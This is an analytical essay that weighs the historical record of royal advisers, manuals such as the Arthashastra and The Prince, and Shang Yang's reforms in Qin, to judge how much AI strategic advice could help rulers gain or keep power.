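# Court advisers, political technologists and consultants: what their record suggests about AI strategic advice to rulers

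## What rulers' advisers do, and how to tell whether their advice mattered

Strategic counsel is advice on how to gain, keep or use political power. It doesn't include the work of carrying out that advice. People have advised kings, sultans, presidents and would-be presidents in this way for more than two thousand years, for pay or in the hope of it. An adviser's principal is the ruler, candidate or plotter they serve. Artificial intelligence has made the value of such advice a practical question. If AI could give anyone first-rate strategic counsel, how much power would that bring?

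Some researchers expect advanced AI to give rulers and would-be rulers better strategic advice than any human could, and expect that advice to help them take or hold power, perhaps with very few people behind them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a country, a group or a single person on geopolitical strategy. He adds that it could also work out how best to use the other tools he fears in the hands of an autocrat: autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda.

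Nobody has yet watched a superhuman strategist serve a ruler over a whole career, so the nearest evidence comes from human strategists. Amodei's analogy to Otto von Bismarck relies on this evidence, but it is slightly awkward because Bismarck did much more than advise. He headed the Prussian government and then the German one, negotiated treaties, and gave orders to officials who had to obey them. An AI system might match his judgement and still have none of his authority, so it matters a good deal which of the two produced his results.

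Heads of state have begun to put political questions to chatbots. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026) quotes a report in *Time* magazine that Donald Trump spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, when Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok described Maduro as a dictator whom most of the country disliked, and predicted that his fall would please many people there. The following month, after Trump had ordered the mission to seize Maduro, celebrations did break out, and officials told the magazine that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious. It is hard to tell whether the conversation changed anything, and historians face the same question about Cardinal Richelieu.

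### The jobs of an adviser

Part of the difficulty lies in the word "adviser", which covers at least five jobs.

Supplying information is an adviser's humblest task and often takes up most of the day. Philip II of Spain received as many as 16,000 petitions in a single year and complained of "these devils, my papers". Iskander Rehman's *How to Get Ahead in Washington* (2022) describes how the secretaries and counsellors of that period had to sort through such papers before they could recommend anything. Politicians now use chatbots for some of the same work. Jane Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. His office said he had used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

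That defence assumes that an adviser can inform a decision without shaping it. Robert Schub's *Informing the Leader* (2022) gives some reason to doubt this. Schub studied records of top-level American deliberations in Cold War crises and separated the information that advisers supplied from the policies they promoted. He argues that in a crisis an adviser's department matters through the information its people bring. This differs from an old rule in the study of government, which holds that officials push the policy that suits their department, so that diplomats want talks and soldiers want force. On Schub's account, an adviser can influence a ruler's decision without recommending a policy.

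Analysing a situation means telling the principal what kind of trouble he is in and how other people will behave. Grok's answer about Venezuela was analysis. Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman who lived through the Italian wars of the early sixteenth century, thought his colleagues did this badly because they worked out what a prince would do if he were reasonable, when they should have studied the prince's character. He also wrote that "the predictions of wise men are nearly always wrong". This is the impression of one gloomy man, but he had been present at many such discussions.

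Proposing a plan goes a step further, and running it is a separate job, though the two are easy to confuse after a success. Rehman quotes Giovanni Botero, who published a treatise on reason of state in 1589, comparing an over-subtle plan to a clock, which stops more easily the more intricate its works are. A cleverer plan demands more of the people who carry it out, so a cleverer adviser may be worth nothing extra to a ruler whose officials are slow, frightened or corrupt.

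The last job is taking the blame. Elizabeth I blamed her secretary William Davison for sending off the death warrant of Mary, Queen of Scots, without her permission. According to an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, she said she had ordered him to keep the warrant secret, and he said he had taken this to mean telling only the privy councillors. Rulers have long found "evil counsellors" useful in this way, and the counsellors have known it. In a passage of his *Discourses* reprinted in Quillette's *The Ear Whisperers* (2021), Machiavelli told advisers to put their case with moderation and without assuming responsibility for it, so that the prince would seem to have chosen freely. An adviser may thus be useful even if his ideas are poor, and one who is famous in the archives may have served his ruler mainly by being dismissed at the right moment.

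Only analysis, planning and the information used for them count as strategic advice. If an adviser did all five jobs, his success is weak evidence of the value of his advice until someone separates what each job contributed.

### Gaining power and keeping it

Advice may also help a principal into office but do nothing to keep him there. A candidate or plotter has to succeed once, on a known date, against opponents he can usually name. After he takes power he has to keep succeeding, and some of the people who could bring him down work for him, including the adviser.

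*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin 2011) models the loyalty-competence trade-off, in which an abler subordinate may also be a more dangerous traitor. In the model, a competent vizier is a greater risk to the ruler because he is better at telling the plotters apart. Threats do not fully solve the problem, because a ruler can punish a traitor only if the ruler survives the plot. Weak and vulnerable rulers in the model therefore hire mediocre but loyal men. The paper derives this result from a game with two kinds of player, not from a count of real viziers. If the model describes real courts even roughly, the rulers who most need first-rate advice are the least able to risk hiring a competent adviser.

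### The kinds of adviser

The human record includes people who did very different mixtures of these jobs:

- Manual writers set down advice for princes: Kautilya in ancient India, Nizam al-Mulk in the Seljuk empire, Machiavelli in Florence.
- Travelling persuaders went from court to court in China's Warring States with reforms and alliances to offer; Shang Yang found his patron in the state of Qin.
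- Chief ministers governed in a monarch's name, as Richelieu did in France, the Count-Duke of Olivares in Spain and the Köprülü family in the Ottoman Empire.
- General staffs and security councils made advice a permanent office, with Prussia as the model.
- Analysts at research institutes, above all the RAND Corporation, brought data and formal methods to the American war in Vietnam.
- Coup planners wrote handbooks on seizing a state, or hired themselves out to seize one.
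- Political technologists, as post-Soviet countries call them, manage elections, parties and media for those in power, often by deception; Vladislav Surkov did so for the Kremlin.
- Campaign consultants sell their skills to candidates, often abroad: Paul Manafort worked for Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine, and others for Boris Yeltsin and Viktor Orbán.
- Consulting firms such as McKinsey sell plans to governments, among them the Gulf monarchies and South Africa.

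Chief ministers are the most famous of these advisers but the least useful for isolating the value of advice, because they held the royal seals and controlled the treasury as well as advising the king. The writer of a manual had no authority over anyone, so if a prince who followed a manual did better than one who did not, that would be strong evidence that the advice helped. However, there is rarely proof that a prince followed a manual.

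### Four tests

Even if there is no general doctrine of good advising, we can ask the same questions of each case and see how often the adviser's claim holds up. *Political Advice: Past, Present and Future*, a collection edited by Colin Kidd and Jacqueline Rose, has 14 contributors, and ConservativeHome's reviewer concluded that "the lesson of the book is that there are no lessons." That seems right as a warning against such a doctrine.

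The questions need to be strict because two errors make advisers look better than they were. Attribution bias is the tendency to credit an outcome to a visible person's skill instead of to circumstances or chance. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method by its successes because people have forgotten or hidden the failures. Advisers have an interest in encouraging both errors. Some have exaggerated their part in a victory, and strategists of failed coups seldom publish their methods.

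**1. Is there a record from the time, and not only a later memoir?** A dated memorandum can't be shaped by hindsight, unlike a memoir or a later interview. But rulers and advisers both like secrecy, and much of the best advice was probably given in private conversation. The Grok story is weak on this test because Grok's answer comes from one unnamed official and became public about ten months later, when the outcome of the operation was known. Han records that when reporters asked Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." A better record may exist, since chatbots usually keep a log. *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, have asked the White House to preserve the exchanges, arguing that they may count as official records.

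**2. Did the advice differ from what the principal would have done anyway?** This is a counterfactual question about what would have happened without the adviser or the advice. Euronews raised it in *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats at the time of the conversation, so he hardly needed a chatbot to persuade him to use force. Grok may have removed a last doubt about how the public in Caracas would react. It may equally have told him what he already believed, since Maduro's unpopularity was well known.

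A ruler doing what an adviser recommended is generally weak evidence that the advice mattered, because rulers choose whom to listen to. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis but also design the decision process to regulate their influence. A king who wants a war can appoint a minister who wants one too. The evidence is stronger when a ruler changed his position after hearing the advice, or did something he had resisted for years.

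**3. Is there a comparison?** The best comparison would be the same ruler with another adviser, or the same adviser with another ruler. Such pairs exist, but the difference within a single pair may be due to luck. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) examined how much luck could explain, though for leaders rather than their advisers. They measured how closely changes in an outcome such as economic growth followed changes of leader, then repeated the measurement many times with the order of the leaders shuffled at random. If the true order fits the outcome no better than the shuffled ones do, the gap between a "good" leader and a "bad" one may be chance.

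The study found that political leaders have real effects, particularly outside democracies. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, the effects were much weaker for American governors and mayors, who like to take credit for jobs and falling crime. Smith and Gray's *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* has since adapted the method to the long but incomplete data available for pre-modern history.

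The finding about leaders roughly limits how much their advisers can matter, because an adviser who only advises has to work through the leader. If it makes little difference to a city's crime rate who the mayor is, it can hardly make much difference who advises the mayor. Advisers can matter more in autocracies. But this limit applies to results such as growth, and not necessarily to whether a ruler stays in power, since a ruler can wreck an economy and still keep a firm grip on power.

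**4. Do money, force, fraud or the economy explain the result equally well?** US forces removed Maduro, and the crowds who celebrated had their own reasons. No forecast, however good, was the main cause. But advice often tells a ruler how to use the money or soldiers he already has, so a fair test is whether the same resources, used in the obvious way, would have brought the same result.

### An invented case

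Suppose a prime minister named Darro runs for president and hires a foreign consultant, Lind, eight months before the vote. Lind writes a memorandum recommending that Darro campaign on pensions instead of the national language, and that Darro's friends quietly pay for a third candidate to draw votes from the main challenger. Darro does both. He wins with 47 per cent of the vote to the challenger's 43, while the third candidate takes 8 and minor candidates share the rest. In a later memoir, Lind credits the victory to his advice on pensions.

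The written record supports Lind, since the memorandum survives with a date and Darro's initials. The second test supports only part of his claim. Cabinet minutes from before his arrival show the finance minister already pressing for a pensions campaign, but nobody had mentioned a third candidate. Comparison with other elections counts against him, because Darro's party had won the previous presidential election by five points without Lind, and Lind's next client followed the same plan and lost. The fourth test also counts against him, because the treasury raised pensions by a fifth in the month before the vote and state television ignored the challenger, either of which could have been worth more than four points.

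The remaining way Lind's advice could have changed the result is through the third candidate, who took 8 points. If he had not stood and all his voters had chosen one or other of the two main candidates, the challenger would have needed more than 6 of those points to win. If the voters who did not go to the challenger had stayed at home, the challenger would have needed only a little over 4. A survey of second choices could show whether the challenger would have gained enough votes. Lind may well have decided the election through the half of his memorandum that dealt with the third candidate, which he left out of his memoir.

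A year later, the pension rise has emptied the treasury, and the unpaid army removes Darro from office. Lind's advice may have helped his client gain power, but the memorandum contained nothing about keeping it.

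## Kautilya, Nizam al-Mulk and Machiavelli: advice written down for princes

Manuals are the closest human precedent for strategic advice on its own, because a book has no authority behind it. A manual is also available to anyone who can read it, including the prince's enemies.

Historians call these books mirrors for princes, because a ruler was supposed to look into one and see how he ought to behave. Almost every farming society before modern times produced some, according to Wellesley College's *Medieval Arabic and Persian Mirrors for Princes*; China's include the *Han Feizi* and the *Book of Lord Shang*. Perret and Péquignot (2023) acknowledge in *A Critical Companion to the 'Mirrors for Princes' Literature* that scholars have never agreed on what the term covers. Many mirrors are mainly about virtue, but the *Arthashastra*, the *Siyasatnama* and *The Prince* also cover power in some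 depth, and each comes with a story about its author's career.

### Twelve kings, six measures and four temptations

*Kautilya's Arthashastra*, a Sanskrit treatise on government, bases its foreign policy on geography. Kautilya calls the king he advises "the conqueror". Any king on the conqueror's border counts as an enemy, and the king on the far side of that enemy counts as a friend. The pattern continues outward with the enemy's friend, the friend's friend and the enemy's friend's friend. Behind the conqueror are another enemy and another friend, each with an ally. Two more kings complete the circle of twelve. The middle king borders both the conqueror and his enemy and can resist either of them alone. The neutral king is further away and can resist any one of the others.

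Kautilya's idea is that neighbours want the same land, while two kings with a common enemy have a reason to help each other. This fits France and Russia well, since they became allies in the 1890s with Germany between them, but it fits the United States and Canada badly. Kautilya seems to have known that location alone didn't determine who was a friend or an enemy, since he also allows for enemies who are merely hostile and friends whom a king has to court.

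The conqueror then has six measures to choose from. He can make peace, make war, stay neutral, march, seek a stronger king's protection, or make peace with one king while fighting another. Kautilya counts six, rather than the two (peace and war) he attributes to a rival teacher, because the conditions for each differ. Roughly, a weaker king should make peace and a stronger one should fight. A king should wait if neither side can hurt the other, and find a protector if he can't defend himself. Before invading, he should compare strengths, terrain, season and likely losses. Kautilya tells him to "keep quiet" unless the comparison favours him.

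So nearly everything depends on an estimate of relative strength. The book lists what to count, including the treasury, the army and the quality of the king's deliberation, but the king has to make the estimate himself. It also allows him to let a rival grow stronger for a while if he expects the rival to ruin himself through drink, gambling and cruelty.

Kautilya has the king test his ministers with four traps. In the first, a religious appeal, the king dismisses a priest, who then uses spies to tell each minister that the king is unrighteous and that everyone else has agreed to replace him. In the second, a dismissed general offers each minister money to join a plot to murder the king. In the third, a woman disguised as an ascetic tells the minister that the queen is in love with him and has arranged a way into her chamber. In the fourth, a test of fear, the king arrests all the ministers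 together, and an agent who pretends to have been in prison suggests that they kill the king. A minister who resists only the money gets a post in revenue, and one who resists only the religious appeal gets a post in the courts. Those who resist all four become chief ministers, and those who fail all four are sent to the mines or the elephant forests.

Kautilya warns that a king should never use himself or his queen as the bait in these tests, because the test may corrupt an honest man who then never recovers. He prefers an outside target. The tests have another weakness that he doesn't mention. A minister who has read the chapter knows that a disgraced priest with a treasonable proposal is probably working for the king, so he will refuse regardless of his real loyalties.

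### Did Kautilya make an emperor?

Tradition attributes the *Arthashastra* to Chanakya, a Brahmin who is said to have helped Chandragupta Maurya overthrow the Nanda dynasty and take the throne towards the end of the fourth century BCE. The stories about Chanakya survive in texts from the fourth to the eleventh century CE, the earliest written some six centuries after the events. If the tradition were true, the *Arthashastra* would be the best evidence we have for the value of strategic counsel, because it would record the methods of a man who had helped put an emperor on the throne.

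The text itself is no better as evidence. In work completed in 1968, the American historian Thomas Trautmann counted how often different parts of the book use small common words, such as the Sanskrit for "and" and "or", which writers choose without much thought. He found that the rates differed too much for a single author. Patrick Olivelle, who published a translation in 2013, thinks that a compiler drew on treatises written between the second century BCE and the first century CE, and that the text changed again afterwards.

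Mark McClish goes further and tries to separate the layers. Wiese's *Review of Mark McClish (2019)* reports his argument that an unknown author wrote a treatise, probably called the *Dandaniti*, in the first century BCE or a little earlier. Some centuries later, he argues, an editor who called himself Kautilya divided it into books and chapters, added whole new books, and inserted the passages in which named teachers disagree. The link with Chanakya came later still. McClish (2019), in *Book announcement*, dates the editor to the third century CE.

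Wiese admires the work but warns that it reconstructs earlier versions from a single surviving one, which he compares to reconstructing Indo-European from English alone. He also finds the case for one editor rather than several fairly weak. Still, all of these datings place the *Arthashastra* after Chandragupta's death, so although he may well have had a brilliant minister, the book is not a record of that minister's advice to him.

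McClish thinks the editor assigned positions to teachers more or less at random, and if he is right, even the book's debates are doubtful as records. In one debate, seven teachers argue about whom a king should appoint. The first recommends the king's old classmates, whom he knows and can trust; the second replies that people who have played with a king despise him. The debate continues in the same way through men who share his secrets, men who have proved their devotion, men who are good with money, hereditary ministers and newcomers. The arguments are good whoever made them, and they show how easy it is to raise a sensible objection to a sensible rule about ministers.

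### A vizier's advice on informants and officials

Nizam al-Mulk's career is much better documented. From 1064 until his death in 1092, he was vizier of the Seljuk empire, which at its height ran from Central Asia to Anatolia. He served two sultans, Alp Arslan and Malik Shah, and wrote the *Siyasatnama*, or "Book of Government", for Malik Shah near the end of his time in office.

Much of the advice in Nizam al-Mulk's *Book of Government* is about officials who cheat the sultan's subjects and hide it from him. Tax collectors should take only what is due, and not before the harvest. The sultan should move collectors and holders of land grants every two or three years, before they become too secure to dislodge. Nizam al-Mulk, himself a vizier, also advises the sultan to inquire secretly into his vizier's conduct. No man should hold two posts, because he will neglect one of them.

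To know any of this, the sultan needs informants. Nizam al-Mulk wants agents everywhere, disguised as merchants, travellers, Sufis (Muslim mystics) and beggars. They should answer to the sultan alone and draw regular pay from the treasury, so that nobody else can buy them. The *Arthashastra* also recommends spies disguised as merchants and ascetics, but its safeguard is to keep the groups of spies from knowing each other. Kautilya trusts a report only when three separate sources agree on it.

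Nizam al-Mulk also recommends employing informants, though he records an argument against them that he does not rebut. When someone asked the sultan Alp Arslan why he kept no official informants, he answered that his friends would trust in his friendship and not bother to bribe an informant, while his enemies would befriend the informant and pay him. The sultan would then hear bad reports of his friends and good reports of his enemies, and sooner or later he would believe some of them.

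This makes the Seljuks an awkward case for the manual, because their empire reached its greatest extent under sultans who, by their own vizier's account, neglected a service he considered one of the foundations of the state. The service may have mattered less than he thought, or the damage from its absence may have come later, in October 1092, when a man dressed as a Sufi stabbed Nizam al-Mulk to death near Nahavand. According to most accounts, the killer was an Ismaili, from the sect whose agents the vizier had been warning about, though some contemporaries suspected a court rival or Sultan Malik Shah himself. The sultan died about a month later, and his family fought over the succession.

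Nizam al-Mulk held power for nearly three decades, which is a better record than most advisers can offer. But he also had the treasury, a network of relatives in office and thousands of soldiers of his own, none of which a reader gets from his book.

### Machiavelli's advice to a new prince

Niccolò Machiavelli wrote *The Prince* about a year after losing office. He had served the Florentine republic as a secretary and envoy until 1512, when the Medici family returned to power and dismissed him. The following year they had him arrested and tortured on suspicion of conspiracy. He later dedicated the book to Lorenzo de' Medici, the family's young head in Florence, and was open about wanting his favour. In *Excerpts from Machiavelli, The Prince*, he begins by saying that people who want a prince's favour usually bring him horses, arms or cloth of gold, but that his own most valued possession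 is his knowledge of what great men have done.

*The Prince* (Standard Ebooks edition) is mainly for new princes, who can't rely on habit and inherited loyalty. Machiavelli advises such a ruler to arm his subjects, since disarming them shows he distrusts them. He should try to win over men who were content under the old government, because they will work hard to clear their names. Those who helped him to power out of discontent are harder to keep, since he can't satisfy them. Above all, he should avoid the people's hatred. Machiavelli thinks no fortress will protect a prince whom the people hate.

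Machiavelli offers a test of ministers "which never fails": a man who thinks more about his own interests than the prince's will never be a good servant. He advises the prince to keep a good minister loyal with enough honours and money that the minister fears any change of ruler. Machiavelli relies on self-interest, whereas the *Arthashastra* relies on traps. He doesn't explain how the prince can tell what a clever minister is thinking, which was the original difficulty.

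Machiavelli argues that a prince can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but that people stop respecting a prince if everyone may tell him the truth. He therefore advises the prince to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. The prince should ask them about everything, listen patiently, decide alone and then stick to the decision. Machiavelli warns against the example of the Emperor Maximilian, who consulted nobody, revealed his plans only by starting to carry them out, and then dropped them when the people around him objected.

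Machiavelli then argues that a prince who is not wise himself can't be well advised, which limits the value of any adviser and of Machiavelli's own book. If the prince has several counsellors, each will pursue his own interests, and the prince won't be able to reconcile or correct them. If by luck he hands everything to one very capable man, he will govern well for a short time, until that man takes the state from him. Egorov and Sonin modelled this trade-off between loyalty and competence nearly five centuries later.

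The claim is probably too strong. Machiavelli himself describes a middling kind of mind that can't come up with good ideas but recognises them in others, and a prince with such a mind could gain a lot from advice. He rules out help only for a prince who can't tell good advice from bad.

Machiavelli did not get his post back. The Medici eventually paid him to write a history of Florence and gave him some minor commissions, but when they fell from power in 1527 the restored republic did not employ him either, and he died that summer. According to the preface to an English edition of *The Prince*, his contemporaries "scorned and spurned" his advice. He was a first-rate analyst of how to please princes, but he couldn't use his analysis to win over the one he needed, though this doesn't prove that his advice was bad.

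### What the books were mostly about

These three are famous partly because they are unusual. *Mirrors for Princes and Sultans* (Blaydes, Grimmer and McQueen, 2016) takes a wider sample, using a computer to compare 46 books of advice written between the sixth and seventeenth centuries, 25 from Christian Europe and 21 from the Islamic world. The sample includes the *Siyasatnama* and *The Prince*.

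The researchers cut the books into 9,838 short sections, ignored word order, and merged synonyms, so that "God" and "Allah" counted as the same word. Each book became a list of counts for 2,124 terms. A statistical model then identified words that tend to occur together, sorted every section into one of 60 narrow subjects, and grouped those subjects under four broad themes. The researchers chose how many subjects and themes to use after testing alternatives, and named the themes once they had read the model's groupings.

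| Broad theme | Average share of a book |
|---|---|
| The art of rulership | 37% |
| Personal virtues, habits and relationships | 24% |
| Religion | 22% |
| Political geography and the natural world | 17% |

Christian and Muslim authors divided their attention in much the same way overall, but their books changed differently over time. Religion takes up less and less of the Christian books, especially after about 1150, but holds fairly steady in the Muslim ones. In the Muslim books, the trends for several of the largest subjects change direction around 1100, when Turkic peoples were moving into the region. The later abstract of *Mirrors for Princes and Sultans* dates this turning point more broadly, to the eleventh to thirteenth centuries. It also describes *The Prince* as the culmination of a long European trend away from religious argument rather than a sudden break. Blaydes and colleagues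 are cautious about the trends because few books survive in translation for any one period.

The largest of the narrow subjects, the duties and character of an exemplary king, fills about 6 per cent of an average book. The acquisition and exercise of power fills 1.3 per cent. The model allows each section only one subject, so some advice about power must be counted under other subjects, but 1.3 per cent is still a small share for a kind of book that people now remember mainly through Machiavelli.

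The authors' motives help explain this. Many wanted a position at court or closer ties with the royal family, and a ruler who publicly accepted such a book got credit for the virtues in it. Authors often opened by saying that the king already had these virtues and didn't need the advice. Sycophancy was thus a convention of the genre, although some authors slipped in criticism through their choice of stories.

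### Did any ruler succeed by the book?

A manual can help a ruler only if he or someone near him has read it, which is harder to show than one might expect. In the volume edited by Perret and Péquignot, Hans-Joachim Schmidt traces a seventh-century Irish tract on the abuses of the age. Later authors quoted it for centuries, but the volume offers no proof that it was known at any royal court. The readers of early mirrors for princes were mostly clergy, who passed the ideas on to kings or only to other clergy. The *Arthashastra* has a similar history. McClish's *The Dependence of Manu's Seventh Chapter on Kauṭilya's Arthaśāstra* shows that the *Laws of Manu*, a major Hindu legal text, took most of its chapter on kings from the *Arthashastra*. This is strong evidence that another author read it, but it doesn't show that a ruler did.

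The best case for *The Prince* may be Thomas Cromwell, the minister who managed Henry VIII's break with Rome. Cardinal Reginald Pole claimed in 1539 that Cromwell had recommended the book to him about ten years earlier. Pole thought it was "written by the finger of Satan", in a line quoted by The Lamp. Cromwell certainly governed as if he had read it, and Henry kept his throne and gained control of the English Church. But Pole hated Cromwell and was recalling an old conversation, and *The Prince* was not printed until 1532, so Cromwell would have needed a manuscript. Henry also had the advantages of an inherited crown and a compliant Parliament, and Cromwell himself was beheaded in 1540.

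The case of Abu Hammu II in North Africa is clearer, because he had done what he taught and we know whom he was teaching. He won back the kingdom of Tlemcen, in what is now Algeria, from his rivals the Marinids, and then wrote a manual of government for his son and heir, Abu Tashfin. In 1389 Abu Tashfin took the throne by defeating his father, who died in the fighting. If the book helped Abu Tashfin gain power, it helped him against its author. But he had a Marinid army with him, which explains the victory well enough without the book.

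A defender of manuals could reasonably say that good advice may work slowly, by teaching generations of officials to check their informants and not to tax peasants before the harvest, so no single reign would show the effect. Rulers and their servants wrote and copied these books for a thousand years, and some of the writers were kings who wrote for their own sons and had no job to win. It seems unlikely that they were all wasting their time. A prince who had never considered that his minister might have private interests would surely learn something from chapter 22 of *The Prince*.

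This is plausible, but it gives more reason to think that a manual can help a ruler avoid beginners' mistakes than that it can tell him what to do when his throne depends on it. The best evidence is Machiavelli's own review of Roman emperors, in which he finds that only one harsh ruler, Severus, and one mild one, Marcus Aurelius, ended well. Caracalla copied the harshness of Severus, his father, and was murdered by one of his own officers. Machiavelli says Caracalla lacked his father's ability, which may be true, but this doesn't help a reader judge whether he has enough ability himself.

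The value of a fortress also depends on circumstances. The Countess of Forlì survived a revolt by waiting in hers for help from Milan, but it did her little good later, when Cesare Borgia attacked and her people sided with him. Machiavelli ends by praising both the prince who builds fortresses and the prince who doesn't. Pope Julius II succeeded by acting rashly every time, because the times happened to reward rashness. Machiavelli thinks Julius would have been ruined if they had called for caution, since he could not have changed his nature. He estimates that fortune decides about half of what we do.

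Readers of modern coup manuals face the same problem of timing. A good manual can list the considerations better than most princes would, but someone still has to look at the actual city, army and people and decide which rule applies. Machiavelli makes this point before discussing fortresses, writing that nobody can give a final judgement without "the particulars of those states in which a decision has to be made". He had spent fourteen years collecting such particulars for Florence, and he was really offering the Medici that experience, but they could have the book without hiring him.

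## Shang Yang and the travelling persuaders: advice in China's Warring States

Unlike the Medici, Lord Xiao of Qin hired the man who offered him advice, Shang Yang. Qin was then a weak state on the western edge of the Chinese world. About 140 years later its king ruled all of China, and Chinese tradition gives Shang Yang much of the credit. This is the strongest case we have that strategic advice changed who held power. Xiao certainly knew Shang Yang's proposals, and he carried out many of them.

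### Advisers for hire

In the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), seven large states fought for control of what is now northern and central China. According to Lander's *Making Use of the Land* (2022), as the large states absorbed smaller ones, they left behind a class of impoverished aristocrats who made ideal officials. These men went from court to court looking for work. A ruler who hired one could learn how a rival's government worked, and an adviser whom one king ignored could take the same proposals to that king's enemy.

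Shang Yang came from the ruling family of a tiny state and first looked for a post in Wei, the leading power of the day. *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang* (Pines, 2024) relates that he failed to advance there and moved west to Qin, which had recently lost valuable territory to Wei. Duke Xiao had become Qin's ruler in 361 BCE, aged 21, and was inviting foreigners to tell him how to restore the state's strength. He promised them high office and land, according to the encyclopaedia article *Duke Xiao of Qin*. In 359 Shang Yang defeated the conservative ministers in a court debate. He argued that the great kings of the past had each made laws to suit their own times, so nobody was obliged to copy them.

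The main account of Shang Yang's life is a biography by the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than two centuries later. His work is often the only surviving evidence for the period, as Pines notes in *Biases and Their Sources* (2005). The biography contains a good deal of legend, but excavated texts confirm some of its details. Another source is the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of essays by Shang Yang and his followers. Seven of its chapters use the word for "I" that a minister used when addressing his ruler, so they may derive from real memoranda. Pines thinks most of the datable chapters come from Shang Yang's lifetime or the generation after it.

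### From households to armies

Shang Yang became chief minister and carried out two rounds of reform, in 356 and 350 BCE. The *Book of Lord Shang* observes that people find farming bitter and war dangerous, and will avoid both if they can get rich or respected in some other way. It therefore advises the ruler to close off the other ways.

Shang Yang replaced aristocratic titles with a ladder of ranks, eventually twenty, that most men could climb whatever their birth. LibreTexts' *Earned Social Rank* gives the basic rate as one step in rank and five acres of land for each enemy head. Rank also brought legal privileges and the right to slaves. An heir normally received a rank one or two steps below his father's, but the heir of a soldier killed in action received the full rank. The system gave poor farmers a reason to fight and even to risk death, and it ended noble families' monopoly on high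 position.

A state can't conscript men it doesn't know about, so Qin listed the members of every household. It also broke up extended families into small ones that owed tax, labour and military service directly to the state. Mutual liability kept families from evading these duties. If a man committed a serious crime, his relatives, neighbours and superiors could be punished too, which gave them a motive to report him. The army applied the same principle to squads of five men. In one passage of the *Book of Lord Shang*, a family sending a soldier to war warns him that if he disobeys orders, "you will die, and I shall die." An official who denounced a guilty superior would inherit his post.

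The land reforms fed the army. The state took over large areas, divided them into strips of standard width and promised each household about eleven acres, even if nobody in it held a rank. In return it collected grain, which it stored in local granaries and handed out to soldiers and labourers. Lander found strips close to the legal width of 332 metres in satellite images of the country near Qin's capital, though he says fieldwork would be needed to prove they are that old. The *Book of Lord Shang* also proposes heavy levies on merchants and on rich households with many idle dependants, to force them into farming.

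Finally, appointed officials ran the counties. An aristocrat with his own land could keep back men and grain, or use them against his lord, but an appointee had no land of his own. Chen's *State Formation and Bureaucratization* (2024) uses a formal model to argue that this difference matters most in wars of conquest. Landowners will fight hard to defend their own property but gain little from attacking somebody else's. A ruler who owns the land and controls appointments can make his administrators take part anyway.

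Documents from a well at Liye, a Qin garrison town in the south, have largely removed historians' suspicion that writers under the next dynasty exaggerated how far Qin controlled its people. Officials there kept registers of households, boats, tools, arrows, debts and chestnut orchards, as well as lists of the registers themselves. But these documents date from more than a century after Shang Yang's death, so they are better evidence that the system existed than that he designed all of it.

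### What Qin did with its army

The political scientist Victoria Hui counted the wars involving at least one great power before and after the reforms began. The table uses the figures in Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), with a last row that adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

| | 656–357 BCE | 356–221 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 161 | 95 |
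| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |
| Wars that Qin started, per decade | 0.4 | 3.8 |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the later period. Its enemies responded with only eight joint campaigns, and Qin defeated or broke up five of them. Lander estimates that Qin grew from about 100,000 square kilometres in 350 BCE to at least two million in 210 BCE.

These figures show a great change, but not how quickly it came. Shang Yang died in 338 BCE, and Qin did not catch up with Qi, the strongest state in the east, until 288. By then the reforms had had nearly seventy years to take effect, and much else had happened in that time.

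Hui argues that Qin needed bribery and deceit as well as the reforms, and probably could not have conquered the other states without them. After Qi crushed Wei in 341 BCE, Qin invaded Wei too. The Qin commander, who Sima Qian says was Shang Yang himself, was unsure that he could win in open battle. He invited the Wei commander to peace talks, captured him and then took territory with little fighting. In about 260, after two years of failing to beat the state of Zhao, Qin bribed high officials there to have their best general dismissed, and Zhao suffered a crushing defeat. In 247, an alliance under a general from Wei defeated Qin. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king of Wei dismissed him, and no effective alliance against Qin formed again.

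The other six states made this much easier. In 27 of the 95 wars in the later period, these states attacked one another. When Qin asked Zhao for peace in 279 so that it could invade Chu safely, Zhao agreed, although by then Qin was plainly a threat to everyone.

### Would Qin have won without him?

Shang Yang did not invent most of what he recommended. Wei had begun similar reforms in about 445 BCE, and Zhao and Chu had followed before he reached Qin. *War and Bureaucratization in Qin China* (Kiser and Cai, 2003) dates Qin's own first reforms to 384 BCE, under Xiao's father, who according to Sima Qian registered households in groups of five. So Qin would probably have reformed to some extent without Shang Yang.

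Kiser and Cai argue that centuries of warfare made such reforms possible by weakening the aristocracy and by providing roads and disciplined personnel. If they are right, Shang Yang's advice succeeded partly because the people who would have blocked it had already lost much of their power. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao (2004), in *Spurious Causation in a Historical Process*, objects that most of the large wars came after the reforms. Of the twenty wars with more than 20,000 reported casualties, fifteen took place between 317 and 256 BCE. In his view, the reforms began with three noble families who had divided the state of Jin and knew from experience what strong nobles could do to a ruler. Kiser and Cai replied, in the same issue, that many smaller wars can ruin an aristocracy just as a few large ones can, and that there had been war in about three years out of four.

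Their answer seems convincing about the aristocracy, but Zhao is surely right that reform and war then reinforced each other. Wei's success frightened its neighbours into reforming too, and bigger armies fought bigger wars. On either account, all these states were under strong pressure to move in the same direction before Shang Yang gave any advice.

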